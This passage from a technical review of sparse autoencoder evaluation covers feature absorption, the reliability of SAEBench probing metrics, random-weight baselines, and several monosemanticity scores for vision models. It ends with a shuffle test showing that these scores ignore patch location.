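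Absorption lowers a probing score more when the exception is more common. If 20 of the 80 dog images on which the feature fired are of dalmatians and the feature stops firing on them, the accuracy at $k=1$ drops from 0.85 to 0.75. Adding the dalmatian feature to the probe restores it. If only two of the images are of dalmatians, the drop is 0.01, which is too small to notice. The dalmatian feature's mean difference would then be so small that the probe would probably not select it even at $k=5$.

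SAEBench therefore measures absorption separately, using the task of recognising a word's first letter. Karvonen and colleagues train an ordinary probe on the backbone's activations to find the direction $p$ for, say, "starts with S". They then use sparse probing to find the SAE's main features for that letter, adding another feature as long as it improves the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that splitting does not count as absorption. For each word, they compare how much the main features and the absorbing features contribute along $p$:

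$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} z_i\, w_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} z_i\, w_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\, w_i \cdot p}.$$

If the main features contribute 1 and the absorbing features contribute 3, the word scores 0.75. A word scores 0 if the main features account for all of the activation's component along $p$. The final score is the average over the test words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly.

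Absorption grew with dictionary size for every SAE design tested, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size so that general features survive alongside specific ones. Sparse probing ranked the designs differently. ReLU SAEs with 65,000 features and an L0 above 200 scored best at $k=1$, although ReLU was the worst design on both loss recovered and absorption. An SAE can evidently do well on 35 common concepts even when its features have many exceptions.

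### How large a difference has to be

Karvonen and colleagues noticed that probing scores for different SAEs fell within a narrow range, so it is important to know how much of the differences between them is noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench metrics with three tests.

For the first test, he scored one public SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The SAE has about 65,000 features and was trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated the smallest difference between the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, that would be significant at the 95% level. With five runs, this difference is about $3.93\,s$.

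| Version of sparse probing | Datasets | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, k = 1 | 5 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 113 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SAEBench, k = 5 | 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 113 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

If two SAEs score 0.72 and 0.75 at $k=1$ on the original SAEBench version, a single run of each isn't enough to tell which is better. On sae-probes, a difference of 0.01 would be enough. Chanin attributes this to sae-probes' larger number of datasets and its cross-validated penalty.

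The choice of datasets can also change the conclusion. Chanin scored a second SAE from the same collection, with about 16,000 features. At $k=1$, it scored 0.756 on the SAEBench version and the larger SAE scored 0.722, a pattern that feature splitting would produce. On the 113 datasets of sae-probes, both SAEs scored 0.763.

The second test followed SAEs through training to see whether the metrics could distinguish them and whether their scores improved. The harder version used four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random starting points. Of 34 metrics and settings, only seven showed a difference between the variants that Chanin could distinguish from chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, two were sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$, and the last was part of a causal-editing test called RAVEL. With SAEBench's own probe at $k=1$, a different variant scored highest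 for each of the three starting points.

The third test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each and compared each metric with how closely the SAE's dictionary directions matched the true ones. For probes for a single true feature, the rank correlation with this match was 0.70 at $k=1$ and 0.76 at $k=4$. The correlation was close to zero at $k=1$ for features too rare for an SAE of that size to learn, as it should be. But probing was poor at separating good SAEs from better ones. At $k=16$, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

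Two metrics failed the audit, and Chanin advises against using either. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether classifiers for other classes still work after the features for one class, such as a profession, are removed. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether a biased classifier improves after the features for an unwanted cue, such as gender, are removed. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. With the usual ten removed, TPP did not correlate with how closely the SAEs matched the true directions, and SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

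Sparse probing was the most reliable metric in the audit when run as sae-probes, but it uses only the code $z$, not the dictionary, and more datasets can't fix that limit. Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's dictionary, so that each feature kept its activations but received another feature's direction. The shuffled SAE's reconstruction is nonsense, but its probing accuracy at $k=5$ was 0.857, compared with 0.858 before the shuffle. A sparse probe can show that a feature fires on the right inputs, but it provides no direct evidence that the feature's direction is meaningful in the backbone.

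This seems at odds with the correlation of 0.70 with the quality of the directions. The likely explanation is that ordinary training improves the encoder and the dictionary together, so a score for one is also evidence about the other. That no longer holds when the dictionary is shuffled or was never trained.

Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights, adjusted to match the trained SAE's L0. It scored 0.744 at $k=5$, two thirds of the way from chance (0.5) to the trained SAE's score.

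### What random features can score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, took this comparison further. They trained SAEs normally on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features, and then trained three baselines on the same data with part of each SAE held at or near random values:

- In the **Frozen Decoder**, the dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual, so it learns to make the best use of random directions.
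- In the **Soft-Frozen Decoder**, the directions start out random and can move, but only as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- In the **Frozen Encoder**, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each feature. The activation thresholds and the dictionary still train.

Results for the BatchTopK design with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds, were as follows:

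| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

To measure interpretability, they also had one language model describe each of 200 features from the texts that activated it most. A second model then predicted from the description which other texts would activate the feature.

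According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline, and no single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on every measure. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing. The 0.73 for causal editing comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing.

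"Match" also overstates the probing results in general. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons at $k=1$, across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one layer of a Llama model. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of them. At the later Gemma layer, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.81 and the best baseline 0.76. The study does establish that the baselines score high. In the table, the Frozen Decoder, whose dictionary is random, scores 0.69 at $k=1$, which is 87% of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's score. An accuracy that might suggest a moderately good dictionary can therefore come from a random one.

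The Frozen Decoder result is weaker evidence against probing than it first appears, because probing doesn't use the decoder and this baseline's encoder is fully trained. The Frozen Encoder is a better control. It scored 0.64 at $k=1$, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained at the same layer by probing single entries of the activation vector without an SAE. Training the encoder therefore raised accuracy on this layer from about 0.64 to 0.72, a real gain but a much smaller one than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high baseline score to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probe selects those.

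The causal-editing result is little evidence about probing because it comes from a different test. The experimenter replaces the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The result is also weaker evidence about random features than it appears, because the Soft-Frozen Decoder has considerable room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, while two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal-editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with the dictionary completely frozen it was 0.55.

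Their other experiment used artificial data and concerns reconstruction more than probing. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activation vectors that each combined about 20 of them. Some directions occurred in about 6% of the vectors and others in only a few per million, to imitate the uneven frequencies of features in real models. They trained four SAE designs with the correct number of features and the correct L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which gives each feature its own learned threshold) and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent.

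When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. So the task was possible, at least in that easier version, but the variance explained didn't show which SAE had succeeded. The recovery rates may not apply to real models, because the artificial space was more crowded, with five dimensions for each active feature compared with about 14 for the Gemma SAEs in the table. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive.

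Korznikov and colleagues didn't run probes on this artificial data, but their results suggest a weakness in probing benchmarks. SAEBench tests common concepts, such as French, Python and sports news. If SAEs mainly recover common features, the benchmark tests them where they are strongest, and an SAE could score well while missing many rarer features.

There is less evidence on random features for vision models. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP only by looking at the images that activated their features. Some trained features at two of the four layers were clearer than the random ones, but many at the other two were ambiguous. Olson and colleagues compared the features of their DINOv2 SAEs with random vectors numerically, but without a probe. For each feature, they took the ImageNet classes that activated it, found the narrowest category containing all of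 them, such as whales, and calculated the share of that category's classes that activated the feature. This share was above 0.99 for 479 of 491,520 SAE features and for six of the same number of random vectors. The difference is large, but random vectors are an easier baseline than an SAE whose encoder was trained with a frozen dictionary.

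## Measuring whether a feature has one meaning: monosemanticity scores

Monosemanticity scores measure how much the inputs that activate a feature have in common. Sparse probes instead find features that detect a given concept, so they can miss the other things those features respond to.

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. Researchers have no agreed way to count concepts, so they measure something easier. People or language models can judge the images that activate a feature most, a program can compute how similar the activating images are, or a researcher can compare the activations with labels. All these methods give a high score to a feature that fires only on koalas, but their scores can differ widely for features with a less clear pattern.

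### Ratings of a feature's top images

The simplest method is to collect the 16 or so images that activate a feature most and try to name what they share. This is slow because an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often use language models instead. Korznikov and colleagues did this for text, and a partly random SAE scored almost as well on their test as the trained ones. A high score on it therefore doesn't prove that training found anything.

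Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the test to SAEs trained on image patches:

1. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model describe each cell.
2. Take a feature's ten top images. For five of them, give a language model the captions and the feature's activation in each cell, and ask what concept the feature represents.
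3. Give the model this concept and the captions for the other five top images and five random images, and ask it to predict the activation in each cell.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

The resulting Autointerpretability Score (AIS) compares values cell by cell, so unlike the other scores in this section, it would change if a feature's activations were moved to other cells.

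To validate AIS, Chiaburu and colleagues had 16 people do the language model's task for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the people's scores correlated with the model's at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be weak or strong. Shuffling the captions lowered one SAE's average AIS from 0.35 to about zero, which confirms that the captions contain useful information. But the same SAE scored only 0.20 with a smaller language model as the judge. A low AIS can therefore reflect a weak judge, or captions that omit the texture a feature detects.

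### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* replaces the human judge with an image encoder. Its MonoSemanticity score (MS) is an average of the similarity between pairs of images, in which a pair counts for more if the feature is strongly active on both. Write $a_n$ for the feature's activation on image $n$. The first step is to rescale the activations to run from 0 to 1:

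$$\tilde{a}_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a}.$$

A separate pretrained encoder, usually DINOv2, then turns each image into a vector. With $s_{nm}$ for the cosine similarity between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$,

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}.$$

Suppose a feature's rescaled activations are 1 on image A, 0.8 on B, 0.5 on C and 0 on D:

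| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| A and C | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| B and C | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Any pair with D | 0 | any | 0 |
| Total | 1.70 | | 0.95 |

The score is 0.95/1.70, or about 0.56. A and B look alike, but C resembles neither and still activates the feature at half strength, which lowers the average.

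An earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gave a formula that divided by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, the four images would score 0.95/6, or 0.16. Adding 96 images on which the feature is silent would lower the score to about 0.0002, although the feature would be no less monosemantic. With the final version's formula, the score would stay at 0.56. The paper's reported values only make sense with the final formula, but some later work has used the earlier one.

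The formula requires one activation per image. The paper has no pooling step, because most of its SAEs use whole-image vectors. Anyone applying MS to a patch SAE has to choose a pooling method. Chiaburu and colleagues take the maximum over the patches.

### Agreement with human judgement

The paper tested MS against people's judgements. On a crowdsourcing platform, 71 people answered 1,000 questions, with three answers to each. Each question showed the top 16 images for each of two features, side by side, and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. The majority chose the feature with the higher MS 82.8% of the time.

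Agreement was higher when the two scores were further apart. It was 56.6% when they differed by less than 0.1, close to the 50% expected by chance, about 71% for differences of 0.2 to 0.3, and 100% for differences of 0.8 to 0.9. The overall figure of 82.8% applies if all differences up to 0.9 are equally common, but within a real SAE most are small. In one of the SAEs on CLIP's last layer, the scores have a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so two features picked at random typically differ by about 0.2. People agree with MS on such pairs about two-thirds of the time. The study is good evidence that MS distinguishes very pure features from very mixed ones, but much weaker evidence that it correctly ranks features with similar scores.

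### The effects of sparsity and width

Sparser SAEs have higher scores. For Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, the average MS fell steadily as the number of features allowed per image increased, while reconstruction improved:

| Features allowed per image | Variance explained | Mean MS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

An average MS is therefore hard to interpret without L0 and the FVU. The SAE with one active feature per image has the highest average MS, but it leaves more than two thirds of the variance unexplained.

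Dictionary width has a more complicated effect. The next table shows it for the same layer, with 20 features allowed per image. Width is the number of features divided by 768, the length of the activation vector.

| Width | Lowest MS | Mean MS | Highest MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 4 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 16 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 64 | −0.12 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The paper emphasises that the highest score rises with width, but the best of 49,152 features would probably score higher than the best of 768 even if the features were no better on average. The mean score peaks at a width of 4 and then falls. Wider SAEs still have more features above any given threshold, so they may suit someone who wants many monosemantic features and can ignore the rest.

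An average MS also can't reveal duplicates, since a thousand copies of one koala feature would all score well. The paper reports a separate check for duplicates, which compared the top 16 images of every pair of features in an SAE with 12,288 features. Of about 75 million pairs, only 20 had an overlap (shared images divided by all images in the two sets) above one half.

### A single meaning can be broad

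MS gives narrower features higher scores. A feature for birds and a feature for owls each have one meaning, but the bird feature would score lower because two photographs of birds are, on average, less alike than two photographs of owls.

For example, the paper trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with nested groups of features sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. The average MS was 0.06 for the three features in the most general group and 0.24 for those in the most specific. The general features could be less monosemantic, but MS would produce the same pattern if every feature had exactly one meaning. An SAE that keeps general features intact, as Matryoshka SAEs are designed to do, may therefore score lower.

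### Dependence on the encoder that judges similarity

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, showed how much MS depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. Some encoders place all images in a narrow cone of directions, so even unrelated images have similar vectors. The average cosine similarity between two images was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.52 for CLIP. When they computed MS with each encoder, the scores followed the same order, with CLIP always giving the highest.

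The original paper's results show the same effect. Features from one CLIP SAE averaged 0.23 when similarity was measured with DINOv2 and 0.62 when it was measured with a smaller CLIP model. Raw neurons averaged 0.01 and 0.48, respectively. A score of 0.5 therefore indicates a very good feature when measured with DINOv2, but is barely above the raw-neuron average when measured with CLIP.

This problem affects rankings less. In the original paper, repeating the user study's comparison with CLIP as the encoder kept agreement with people within about six percentage points of the DINOv2 result at every size of score difference. MS can still be useful if a paper names the encoder, reports the average similarity of random image pairs as a floor, and only compares scores from the same encoder.

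With DINOv2 as the judge, the neurons at CLIP's last layer had a mean MS of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of only 0.0002, so MS hardly distinguishes between them. Rescaling probably causes this and is another reason raw neurons score low. Most SAE activations are exactly zero and stay at zero, but raw neurons also take negative values, so rescaling turns an ordinary value near zero into a positive weight.

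Suppose a raw neuron has the value 5 on the 50 koala photographs in ImageNet's validation set, about 0 on the other 49,950 images, and a minimum of −1. After rescaling, the koalas have the value 1 and most other images have 1/6. The koala pairs have a total weight of 1,225, while pairs of other images have a total weight of about 35 million. The neuron's MS is then almost exactly the average similarity between random images, even though its top images are all koalas. This probably explains part of the large gap the paper reports between raw neurons and SAE features, and comparisons between SAEs are safer.

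### A score without an outside encoder

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that uses only the SAE's code. It adapts the psychologist Amos Tversky's model of similarity, in which shared features make two things more alike and features that only one of them has make them less alike. If a feature has one meaning, the images that activate it should also have many other active features in common. For instance, photographs that activate a feature for wings should often activate features for beaks and feathers too.

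Let $B_n$ be the set of features active on image $n$, where a feature counts as active if it exceeds its mean activation on the training data. Let $A_j$ be the set of images on which feature $j$ is active. In the version they tested, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) is

$$\text{TMS}_j = \operatorname*{mean}_{n \neq m \,\in\, A_j} \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|},$$

estimated from at most 1,000 random pairs. If one bird photograph activates wings, beak, feathers and sky, and another activates wings, beak, feathers and water, they share three of five features and the pair scores 0.6.

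The feature-by-feature comparison of TMS with MS covered 18 SAEs trained on each of DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2. For DINOv3, where MS is least inflated, the correlation was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. For CLIP it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

They also tested whether the scores predict how much a classifier's accuracy falls when a feature is deleted. For each SAE, they trained a classifier on its features, deleted the feature with the largest weight for a class and measured the drop in accuracy on that class. SAEs with higher average scores showed larger drops. The correlations for TMS were 0.84 on DINOv3, 0.78 on CLIP and 0.72 on BLIP2, compared with 0.88, 0.72 and 0.82 for MS. With 18 SAEs per backbone, the differences between TMS and MS are too small to show which score is better. Sparsity may explain much of the correlation, because the sparsest SAEs tended to have both the highest TMS and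 the largest drops when only a few features were deleted.

Part of the advantage of sparse SAEs also comes directly from the TMS formula. Any two images in $A_j$ share at least feature $j$, so if 10 features are active on each image, the lowest possible score for a pair is 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active features, it is 1/127, or about 0.008.

TMS depends on the rest of the dictionary instead of an outside encoder. A feature for the colour red has one meaning, but its TMS is low because it fires on cars, apples and sunsets, which activate different sets of other features. A group of badly trained features that always fire together would score well. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for this by measuring how much the backbone's vectors vary across the images that activate a feature.

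### Features that fire on very few images

If a feature fires on only two images, its MS is the similarity of those two images. Two nearly identical photographs would give the feature a score close to 1, even if it detects only that scene. A feature that fires on a single image has no score, because every pair has a weight of zero.

The widest SAE in the table above probably has many such features. With 49,152 features, about 22 of them active per image, and 50,000 validation images, the average feature fires on only about 23 images. The SAE's lowest score, −0.12, is stronger evidence. A large group of vectors can't all point away from one another. For $n$ equally active images, the average similarity can't be lower than $-1/(n-1)$, so a score of −0.12 means $n$ is at most 9. If the activations are unequal, a similar limit applies to the effective number of images. At least one feature's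 score therefore depends on very few images, and the same may be true of the highest score, a perfect 1.00.

The obvious remedy is to require that a feature fire on a minimum number of images. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes SAE features in image generators, leaves out every feature that fires on fewer than 64 different images. The threshold has to suit the dataset. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a minimum of 64 would remove a feature that fires on every koala image and no others.

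### Weak activations

Top images can make a feature look purer than it is. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on 50 koala photographs and 0.1 on 500 photographs of unrelated things. Its 16 top images are all koalas, so anyone who sees only those will call it a koala feature.

The monosemanticity score (MS) includes weak activations. If koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.01, the feature's MS is only 0.23, because the 500 weak activations form so many pairs. MS therefore depends less on top examples than human ratings do. But the user study didn't test whether people would give weak activations the same weight as MS does, because it showed them only the top 16 images.

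*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) examines the weaker activations by displaying images from the middle and bottom of a feature's activation range as well as the top, and by computing class purity from ImageNet's labels. Binary purity is the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common class, and weighted purity is the same share with each image weighted by its activation. The koala feature looks pure from its top images, but its weighted purity is 50/100, or 0.50, and its binary purity is 50/550, or 0.09. Its MS also indicates that it is mostly impure.

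Class purity doesn't require an encoder to measure similarity, but it counts only ImageNet's 1,000 classes as concepts. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so a feature that fired equally on all of them would have a purity below 0.01.

### Whole images and background patches

MS compares whole photographs, even when the feature comes from a patch SAE. Suppose a feature fires on grass, and most of the photographs that activate it show cows in a pasture. The photographs are similar largely because of the cows, so the feature gets a high MS, and someone looking at its top photographs may well call it a cow feature. A feature that fired on the cows instead would get the same MS if its pooled value on each photograph were the same.

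Xu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by describing features with image crops instead of whole images. They take one crop from each image, around the patch where the feature is most active, and average the embeddings of the 64 crops with the highest activations, weighted by activation. They use this average to find features that match a text such as "red dress", not to score monosemanticity, but the same crops could replace the whole images in MS. A grass feature would then be judged mainly on grass. We still couldn't tell from the crops why the feature fires there, since the backbone may have mixed information about the cow into the vectors of the grass patches.

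### Scores against annotated concepts

Similarity scores can measure whether a feature's images belong together, but they don't identify the concept the images share. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use labels to identify it in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2 for two datasets, CUB and COCO. CUB contains bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes, such as breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object.

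The method treats each feature as either on or off for an image and compares it with each label using the F1 score. Because SAEs often split a concept across several features, the method also matches a label with a small group of features. It picks the feature that best matches the label, sets aside the labelled images that feature covers, and then picks the feature that best matches the rest. Most experiments limit the group to three features, and the search stops earlier if adding another doesn't improve the F1 score.

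Suppose 100 images show a striped belly. One feature fires on 60 of them and on nothing else, so its F1 score is 0.75. A second feature fires on 30 of the other 40 and on 10 images without stripes. Together they form a group that counts as active when either one fires, and the group's F1 score is 0.90.

A feature can match the label "cow" when it actually responds to grass, because the two often appear together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute in each of 2,933 bird photographs and remove one kind of object from each of 2,534 scenes. Their second score, TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features respond to these edits. If a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, the features for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. The score adds up how often each happens and subtracts how often the features switch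 the wrong way.

Label matching and TAPAScore can diverge as dictionaries grow. For TopK SAEs on birds, label matching improved up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the COCO scenes, label matching levelled off at 512 to 1,024 features, after which TAPAScore fell for three of the four SAE designs. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes work best. They also subtract the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary has more chances of an accidental match, as Korznikov and colleagues argued for sparse probing.

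A label-based score gives no credit to a pure feature for something nobody annotated. It also counts any activation above zero as "on", so a faint activation counts as much as a strong one. Some of the edits are flawed too. In a blind recheck, annotators rejected about 11% of the edited bird photographs that an automatic check had passed.

### How the scores compare

Jacquier and colleagues report MS and class purity for the same SAEs, trained on CLIP, the similar model SigLIP2, and a vision transformer trained on class labels. Changes to the training usually move both measures in the same direction. On ImageNet, adding a penalty on the activations that TopK discards raised MS, binary purity and weighted purity in all nine combinations of model and sparsity.

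MS and purity match less closely on the size of an effect. When the number of active features rose from 32 to 128, the MS of the SigLIP2 SAEs fell by 4%, from 0.586 to 0.560, while binary purity fell by 34%, from 0.285 to 0.188. The two scores can also rank backbones differently. With 32 active features, CLIP's SAE had a higher MS than the label-trained transformer's (0.498 against 0.346) but a lower weighted purity (0.290 against 0.417). A backbone trained on class labels may well have features that follow classes more closely, which purity measures directly.

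In a harsher test, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Label matching fell clearly without training, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. But MS, averaged over all of an SAE's features, hardly changed on either dataset, so the average is not useful for comparing SAEs.

There are reasons not to dismiss MS entirely on this evidence. As Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, MS was designed for single features, and an average can hide a minority of very pure ones. Many of their SAEs were also much less sparse than those in the original paper. With 32 active features in a dictionary of 128, the average feature fires on a quarter of all images, and a set that large can't be much more uniform than the dataset. In CUB, every image shows a bird, so even random pairs look alike. The average MS is still a poor summary of an SAE, but a high MS for a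 single feature is informative if the feature fires on a reasonable number of images.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared AIS with MS and several other measures across 27 combinations of SAE design, backbone and dataset. They found no clear relationship between AIS and MS, and the correlation between their published averages for the two scores is about −0.3. They conclude that no single score without ground truth is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable.

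The conclusion is reasonable, but their comparison is weak evidence against MS. They used the formula that divides by the number of pairs, which lowers the score of any feature that is inactive on most images. That would tend to give sparser designs a lower MS, and their sparsest design, with 100 active features per patch, had the lowest MS for every backbone and dataset. However, it had the highest AIS in six of the nine cases. Their other SAEs were hardly sparse, with about 2,400 or 6,000 of 12,288 features active on each patch.

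## Testing whether a score depends on location

The formulas for FVU, sparse probing and monosemanticity don't appear to use the grid of patches. A shuffle test can confirm this, and it works for any other score too.

### The shuffle test

To test whether a score depends on location, we run the backbone on a set of images, encode every patch with the SAE, and compute the score. Within each image, we then randomly shuffle the activation vectors across grid positions, keeping each vector with its code. Everything else stays in place, including the photograph, its labels and any object outlines. We then compute the score again. If no shuffle can change it, the score does not depend on arrangement, overlap or absolute position.

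In symbols, let $H$ be the table of activation vectors for one image, with one row per patch, and $Z$ the table of their codes. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the rows of a table. A score $M$ is independent of location if

$$M(PH, PZ) = M(H, Z) \quad \text{for every } P.$$

With several images, each has its own $P$. If even one shuffle changes the score, the score depends on location. Showing that a score doesn't depend on location takes a proof, because 256 patches can be ordered in more than $10^{506}$ ways, too many to test.

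The shuffle has to come after the backbone, because scrambling the photograph first would make the backbone produce different vectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) describes an experiment that does scramble the images, but to test a way of training rather than a score. The experiment applies one fixed random permutation to the pixels of every image in a dataset before training, which preserves every pixel value but destroys the spatial order. The paper uses it as a failure case for its own method, which relies on smooth patterns that recur in different places.

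### Why the standard scores cannot change

An SAE reconstructs each patch from that patch's vector alone, so a vector that moves takes its reconstruction with it. Write $\pi(i)$ for the patch that ends up at place $i$. After the shuffle, the numerator of the FVU is

$$\sum_{i} \lVert x_{\pi(i)} - \hat{x}_{\pi(i)} \rVert_2^2 = \sum_{i} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2,$$

because both sides add up the same errors in a different order. The mean activation vector is also a sum over patches, so the denominator stays the same. The argument covers L0 and average cosine similarity as well. It also applies to geographic maps. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on vectors that each describe a 10-metre pixel of satellite imagery, and their reconstruction score is a sum over single pixels.

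BatchTopK selects features by comparing patches across a batch, but only during training. For evaluation, both Benson and colleagues and Mencattini and colleagues use a fixed threshold, so each patch's code depends only on its own vector, and shuffling the patches doesn't change it. The shuffle can slightly change a score that is averaged over batches if a batch ends in the middle of an image, because a patch may move into the next batch. Keeping whole images together prevents this.

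The effect of a shuffle on loss recovered depends on the backbone. Attention treats patches as an unordered set unless the model supplies their positions separately. If a vision transformer adds position vectors at the input, the activation vectors already contain the positions and carry them along when shuffled. The final class token therefore stays the same, and so does any loss calculated from it. If a backbone instead rotates vectors by position inside the attention step, the later layers would use the patches' new positions, and the loss could change.

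For sparse probing, the proof takes one line. The maximum and the mean of a feature's values don't depend on their order:

$$\max_i z_{\pi(i),j} = \max_i z_{i,j}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}\sum_i z_{\pi(i),j} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i z_{i,j},$$

where $p$ is the number of patches. Choosing the $k$ features, fitting the classifier and testing it all use these pooled values and nothing else, so the accuracy cannot change. The same is true of any pooling that treats all patches alike, such as counting the patches above a threshold. Pooled probes on text have the same property. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on SAEs with bidirectional features, averages each feature over the tokens in all 35 of its probing tasks, so reordering the token codes would not affect its results.

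The shuffle doesn't change MS, which uses one activation per image. With a patch SAE, this is a pooled value such as the maximum, which doesn't depend on the order of the patches. With a class-token SAE, MS doesn't use patch activations. The similarities depend only on the original photographs, which the test doesn't alter.

TMS is also computed from one code per image. For their DINOv3 backbone, a convolutional network, Filus and Pokuciński average the vectors over the whole grid, and the SAE encodes that average. Shuffling the grid doesn't change the average, so the code and the TMS stay the same.

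### Two maps with the same scores

In this example, an image has 16 patches on a 4 by 4 grid, and an SAE has a single feature with direction (1, 0). Four of the patches have the activation vector (4, 0) and the other twelve have (0, 0). The feature's value is 3 on those four patches and 0 elsewhere, so the SAE reconstructs (4, 0) as (3, 0). In map A, the four patches form the central block. Shuffling the patches produces map B, where no two of the four touch, even at a corner.

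```
 Map A          Map B
 0 0 0 0        0 3 0 0
 0 3 3 0        0 0 0 3
 0 3 3 0        3 0 0 0
 0 0 0 0        0 0 3 0
```

The SAE has a squared error of 1 on each of the four active patches, for a total of 4. The mean activation vector is (1, 0), so the total squared deviation is 4 × 9 + 12 × 1 = 48. The FVU is 4/48, or 0.083, for both maps.

Maps A and B also have the same mean (0.75) and maximum (3), so a probe that predicts "grass" when the pooled value is above a cut-off makes the same prediction for both.

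For MS, suppose the dataset has three more images with maximum activations of 3, 1.5 and 0. After rescaling, the four activations are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. If the first image has a similarity of 0.8 to the second and 0.4 to the third, and those two have a similarity of 0.3 to each other, then

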